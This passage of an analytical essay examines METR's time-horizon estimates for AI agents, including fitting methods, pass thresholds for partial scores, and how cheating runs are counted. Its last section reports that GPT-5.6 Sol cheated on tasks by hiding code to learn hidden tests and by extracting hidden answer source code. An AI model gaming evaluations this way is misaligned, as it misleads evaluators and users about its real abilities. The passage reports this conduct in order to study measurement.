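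If the trend bent because of a one-off change, such as a new training method, horizons would keep doubling at the new rate, but if growth is accelerating smoothly, the doubling time will keep falling. Kwa and colleagues thought that training AI systems to act as agents could have either effect, because the early gains might be the easiest. They recommend a statistical test for a bend if the fast growth continues, but the test would require more agents on both sides of the bend.

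### The dispute over 80% horizons

The second claim in Moss's post is that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The claim depends on the difference between the "typical" horizon, which is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon, which is for a random task of a given length.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and its success on tasks of average difficulty falls with a slope of 1.5. Its typical 80% horizon is then $240/4^{1/1.5}$, or 95 minutes. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. A 95-minute task that much harder than average is therefore like an average task of seven and a half hours, and the agent's chance of success falls by 52 percentage points, from 80% to 28%. A 95-minute task that is easier than average by the same amount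 is like an average 20-minute task, and the chance rises by only 18 points, to 98%.

To get the marginal success rate, we average over all possible deviations:

$$p(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t+s\,z)\big)\big]$$

Here $z$ has a standard normal distribution, and $s$ is the standard deviation of difficulty in log minutes. A factor of 4.7 gives $s = \log 4.7$. The agent's average success is just under 70% on 95-minute tasks and reaches 80% only on 47-minute tasks. At the 50% horizon, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

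| One standard deviation of difficulty | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No scatter | 95 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Like a task 2 times longer | 95 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Like a task 4.7 times longer | 95 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Like a task 100 times longer | 95 minutes | 4 minutes |

Moss's own gap between the typical and marginal horizons is much wider than the one in the third row. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26, while METR's figure is 15 minutes. In the comments, Kwa compared Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes and marginal horizon of about 5 minutes with METR's 42 minutes, apparently for Claude Opus 4.5.

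The reported scatter in difficulty is too small to produce the gap, although Moss attributes the gap to it. If an agent always solved tasks below a certain difficulty and never solved harder ones, scatter alone would separate the two horizons, and they would differ by a factor of only $4.7^{0.84}$, or 3.7, because the 80th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. Differences between the tasks' slopes could help explain the factor of 26, since tasks with very shallow slopes keep average success low even when they are short. The calculation may also contain an error.

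Kwa replied that METR's figure is already close to the marginal horizon, and that METR couldn't have calculated the typical horizon because it doesn't estimate the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Kwa added that better human times would make the fitted slopes steeper and METR's 80% horizons longer. Modelling the remaining differences in difficulty would lengthen them further, up to the typical horizon, but METR wants the marginal horizon.

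Barry had also built a Bayesian model that used the marginal definition. For recent leading agents, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter. He suspected that Moss's scatter was too large because it included errors in the human times. He recalled hearing that, where METR could check the expert estimates, only 60% were within a factor of three of the measured time. He defined his horizons only for tasks with measured times.

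This explanation gets the direction of the effect right, but the effect is too small. With the error sizes Barry later published in METR's research note, removing the errors would reduce the scatter from a factor of 4.7 to about 4, and the marginal horizon would still be far longer than five minutes.

By the end of the exchange, Moss, Kwa and Barry all considered the marginal horizon the useful one. Moss had withdrawn the claim about METR's definition, and Barry agreed that METR doesn't explicitly average over differences in difficulty. They didn't settle how long the marginal horizons are. Moss thought that, for now, estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on the priors. That is hard to reconcile with the post's title, which still states after the revision that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

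Changing the definition shifts horizons by a constant factor of 26 but delays forecasts by less than two years. The factor equals 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months on the linear trend, so Moss's forecast for a one-month 80% horizon moves from February 2029 to October 2030. The delay is only 11 months with the quadratic trend and 14 months with the power law, because horizons grow faster there. Moss summarizes the effect as at most about a year, which is too low for the linear trend.

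### When the trend pulls on the horizons

A joint model also changes the horizons themselves. Because it assumes that agents lie near the trend, it treats the release date as evidence about an agent's ability. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If the task difficulties are known and all the errors are normal, the estimate for agent $j$ is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\,y_j+(1-w_j)\,g(d_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s_j^2}$$

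Here $y_j$ is the ability estimated from the agent's own runs, $s_j$ is its standard error, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of agents around the trend. The trend gets more weight when the agent's own estimate is less precise.

Suppose agents' horizons typically lie within a factor of 1.5 of the trend, and one agent's own runs give a horizon of 320 minutes when the trend predicts 200. If the agent's interval is as wide as that of Opus 4.5 on Time Horizon 1.1 (170 to 729 minutes), the pooled horizon is about 260 minutes. With the wider interval that Opus 4.5 had on the 2025 suite, the pooled horizon is about 230 minutes.

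Partial pooling is sensible for estimating the horizon of one agent. An agent that seems far better than others of its time has probably had some luck, and the pooled estimate corrects for that. But the correction is strongest for agents whose horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks, because their own results are least precise. These are usually the newest agents, and their horizons would be the first evidence of faster growth. A model that assumes a linear trend lowers an exceptional agent's estimated horizon more than one that allows the trend to accelerate.

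The prior for $\omega$ also affects the estimated horizons, because about 15 agents are too few to determine precisely how far agents deviate from the trend. If the prior favours small deviations, the horizons move closer to the trend line. AI coding tools chose the priors for Moss's model. Moss didn't test other priors, but expected them to make little difference because there are so many data. That is reasonable for the tasks' difficulties, which depend on thousands of runs, but less so for the trend, which depends on so few agents.

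METR's two stages avoid this problem because each horizon depends only on the agent's own runs, and anyone can look at the horizons before choosing a trend line. A joint model is better suited to questions that involve several uncertain quantities at once, such as how likely one agent is to be better than another, or when agents will reach a given horizon.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by estimating difficulties and abilities jointly, as Nguyen and Fithian do, and leaving out release dates until the horizons have been estimated. The analyst can then fit a trend that accounts for all the uncertainties in the horizons, including those that agents share, without the trend having influenced the horizon estimates. Pooled horizons would be the wrong data for choosing between a straight line and a curve, because pooling has already moved them towards the assumed trend.

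## Partial scores and disputed runs turned into pass or fail

METR's two-stage method and the joint models both start from a table that records every run as 1 or 0. Every SWAA answer is either right or wrong, but some HCAST tasks return a score between 0 and 1, and RE-Bench scores are based on measurements such as running time or prediction error. METR has to turn these scores into passes and failures before it can fit a curve. It also has to decide how to count a run that got a good score by cheating.

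### A target score or a typical human score

For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues set the pass threshold at the target score that METR gave the people it timed on the task. An agent that misses the target fails, and the human time leaves out people who missed it. For RE-Bench, where every task counts as eight hours long, they set the threshold at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

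A stricter threshold affects the two suites differently. With a higher HCAST target, agents succeed less often, but people also need more time to reach it, so the task counts as longer and the horizon may hardly change. A RE-Bench task counts as eight hours whatever the threshold, so a stricter threshold only lowers the agents' success rates. The people in RE-Bench could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues think may have raised their scores. If so, the thresholds are too high and the agents' horizons too short.

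An average can also be a standard that most people miss. If seven people score 0.4 and one scores 1, the average is 0.475, and only one of the eight reaches it. METR's confidence intervals leave out the error from turning scores into passes and failures, because the bootstrap resamples results that have already been converted.

To see how much a threshold can matter, suppose an agent's eight runs on an eight-hour task score 0.15, 0.30, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.81. The horizons below assume that the agent does equally well on all eight-hour tasks and that its success curve has a slope of 1.

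| Threshold | Runs that pass | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 24 hours |
| 0.5 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 8 hours |
| 0.6 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 changes the horizon by a factor of three, even though the agent's work is the same. The effect on METR's real estimates should be smaller, because many tasks return only 0 or 1, so they give the same result at any threshold in between. It could still be large for an agent like Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon depends heavily on a few RE-Bench tasks.

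A score above the threshold doesn't guarantee usable work. METR reports on its web page of estimates that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Faulty scoring matters most at high success levels. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR warns that broken or unfair tasks could limit every agent's success rate to 98%, which would make every 99% horizon zero.

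### Fitting the scores without a threshold

Thresholds also discard information. With a threshold of 0.5, a run that scores 0.48 counts the same as one that scores 0.15. Kwa and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the continuous scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was nearly two hours, compared with about one hour in the pass-or-fail fit. The repeat analysis used slightly different human timings and rules for success, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole difference.

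Kwa and colleagues think continuous scores provide more information from RE-Bench but make recent agents look too capable. On most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than matching human performance half the time. The eight runs above have an average score of 0.49, but only two would pass a threshold of 0.6.

Continuous scoring is also more common among long tasks. The more lenient standard therefore lengthens the horizons of recent agents most, which makes growth look faster than it is. Kwa and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 still lies above the long-run trend with continuous scores. This is weak evidence that growth has really accelerated, because the scoring bias would push o3 upward too.

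The scale of a score is also partly arbitrary. One RE-Bench task measures the logarithm of a running time, and another measures the share of programming problems solved. If we squared the threshold and all eight scores in the example, the same runs would pass, but the average score would fall from 0.49 to 0.28. At a slope of 1, the horizon based on average scores would fall from nearly eight hours to about three, while the pass-or-fail horizon would stay the same.

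### Statistical models for partial scores

Fractional logistic regression keeps METR's curve but replaces the success rate $S_t$ with the average score. The log-likelihood otherwise stays the same, because it already works for any value between 0 and 1. The horizon is then the task length at which the agent's expected score is 0.5. The continuous-scoring check presumably worked this way, and Ho and colleagues do something similar when they fit S-shaped curves to average scores on whole benchmarks.

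A graded response model is designed for results that fall into ordered grades. METR's staff used such grades to review solutions to issues from their own code repository. A solution scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could merge it into the code, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small flaws, and 1 if it was ready as it stood. On one issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 over five runs. That average could come from either two or three mergeable solutions, so the success rate could be 40% or 60%.

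The graded response model keeps the grades separate:

$$P(Y_{ij}\ge k)=\sigma\big(\beta(\theta_j-b_{ik})\big)$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the grade that agent $j$ gets on task $i$, and $b_{ik}$ is the difficulty of reaching at least grade $k$. In a time horizon model, $b_{ik}$ could be the logarithm of the time that people need to reach that grade. Suppose people need 30 minutes, one hour and two hours to reach the three grades above zero. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would then reach at least those grades in 67%, 50% and 33% of its runs. The horizon would still be measured in human working time, and a run that fell just short of the top grade would count for more than a run graded zero. However, METR would have to measure how long people take to reach each grade.

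Liu and colleagues came close to this approach in *BRIDGE* by treating a valid submission, an above-median score and a medal in the same machine learning competition as three tasks. A graded response model would treat them as three levels of one result. As separate tasks, they violate local independence, because a submission that wins a medal must also be valid.

An analyst can also model the full distribution of scores at each task length. A beta distribution is a natural choice for scores between 0 and 1, but it needs extra probability at exactly 0 and 1 because many of METR's tasks return one or the other. The analyst can then estimate both the average and the spread of an agent's scores, and choose a pass threshold afterwards. The pass rate depends on the spread as well as the average. If an agent's scores are roughly normally distributed around 0.5, it passes a threshold of 0.6 in 2%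 of runs when the standard deviation is 0.05 and in 31% when it is 0.2.

The eleven alternative curves in METR's research note all use pass-or-fail results, so they don't show how much any of these models would change the horizons.

### GPT-5.6 Sol at 11, 71 or 270 hours

A partial score measures how well an agent did the task, but a cheating agent can get full marks without doing it. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR settles their scores. Some tasks that METR revised or removed for Time Horizon 1.1 had been easy to exploit.

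In one RE-Bench task, agents sometimes used forbidden functions in ways that a program couldn't detect, but Kwa and colleagues found that this cheating didn't meaningfully affect the original horizon estimates.

In June 2026, cheating made it impossible to settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public system it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

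| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The Decoder observes that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is either slightly below 16 hours or far above it, depending on how METR counts the cheating. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours", so it is unclear which system ranks higher.

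The estimates are so far apart because of how the likelihood fits the curve. Changing a long task from failure to success raises the weighted total of observed successes, and the predicted total has to rise with it. The results on short tasks haven't changed and still constrain the left side of the curve, so it rises mainly on the right. This makes the curve flatter and moves the point where it crosses 50% much further out.

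Suppose an agent honestly completes 90% of one-hour tasks. It also attempts twelve 16-hour tasks, all with the same weight. It completes five honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in every run on the other four. With only two task lengths, the logistic curve passes exactly through both success rates, and the horizon in hours is

$$\log h=\frac{L_1}{L_1-L_{16}}\,\log 16$$

where $L_1$ and $L_{16}$ are the log-odds of success on one-hour and 16-hour tasks.

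| The four cheated tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0.91 | 11 hours |
| Discard | 5 of 8 (63%) | 0.61 | 37 hours |
| Count as successes | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0.40 | 256 hours |

The success rate on long tasks less than doubles, but the horizon becomes 23 times longer. As the denominator $L_1-L_{16}$ approaches zero, the horizon grows without bound. One more success on a 16-hour task would raise the horizon from 256 hours to nearly 32,000. Resampled datasets with few failures on long tasks also produce very long horizons, which makes METR's upper limit of 11,400 hours less surprising.

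Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If a task has only one honest run left, that run determines its success rate, and the task keeps its full weight. Discarding runs also assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol would do as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar tasks where it didn't. If it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, those tasks are unusually hard for it and the 71-hour estimate is too high.

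Counting the cheated runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have completed any of them honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have completed them all. If METR found all the cheating, the estimate for honest work should lie between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours. METR's likelihood also allows an analyst to count each cheated run as a fraction of a success. Counting each as half a success would give 26 hours in the example, but the data don't show which fraction is right.

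METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. All three depend on which runs it identified as cheating, and it doesn't trust its suite to measure horizons above 16 hours. It also believes that the agent's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often an agent cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have a different horizon with different instructions.

For someone who wants to delegate work, 11.3 hours is the most useful figure, because a solution that exploits the tests doesn't get the work done. For someone assessing a system's risks, it may be too low, since GPT-5.6 Sol might be able to complete some of those tasks without exploiting the tests. METR concluded that the system's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading systems. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI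 also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.
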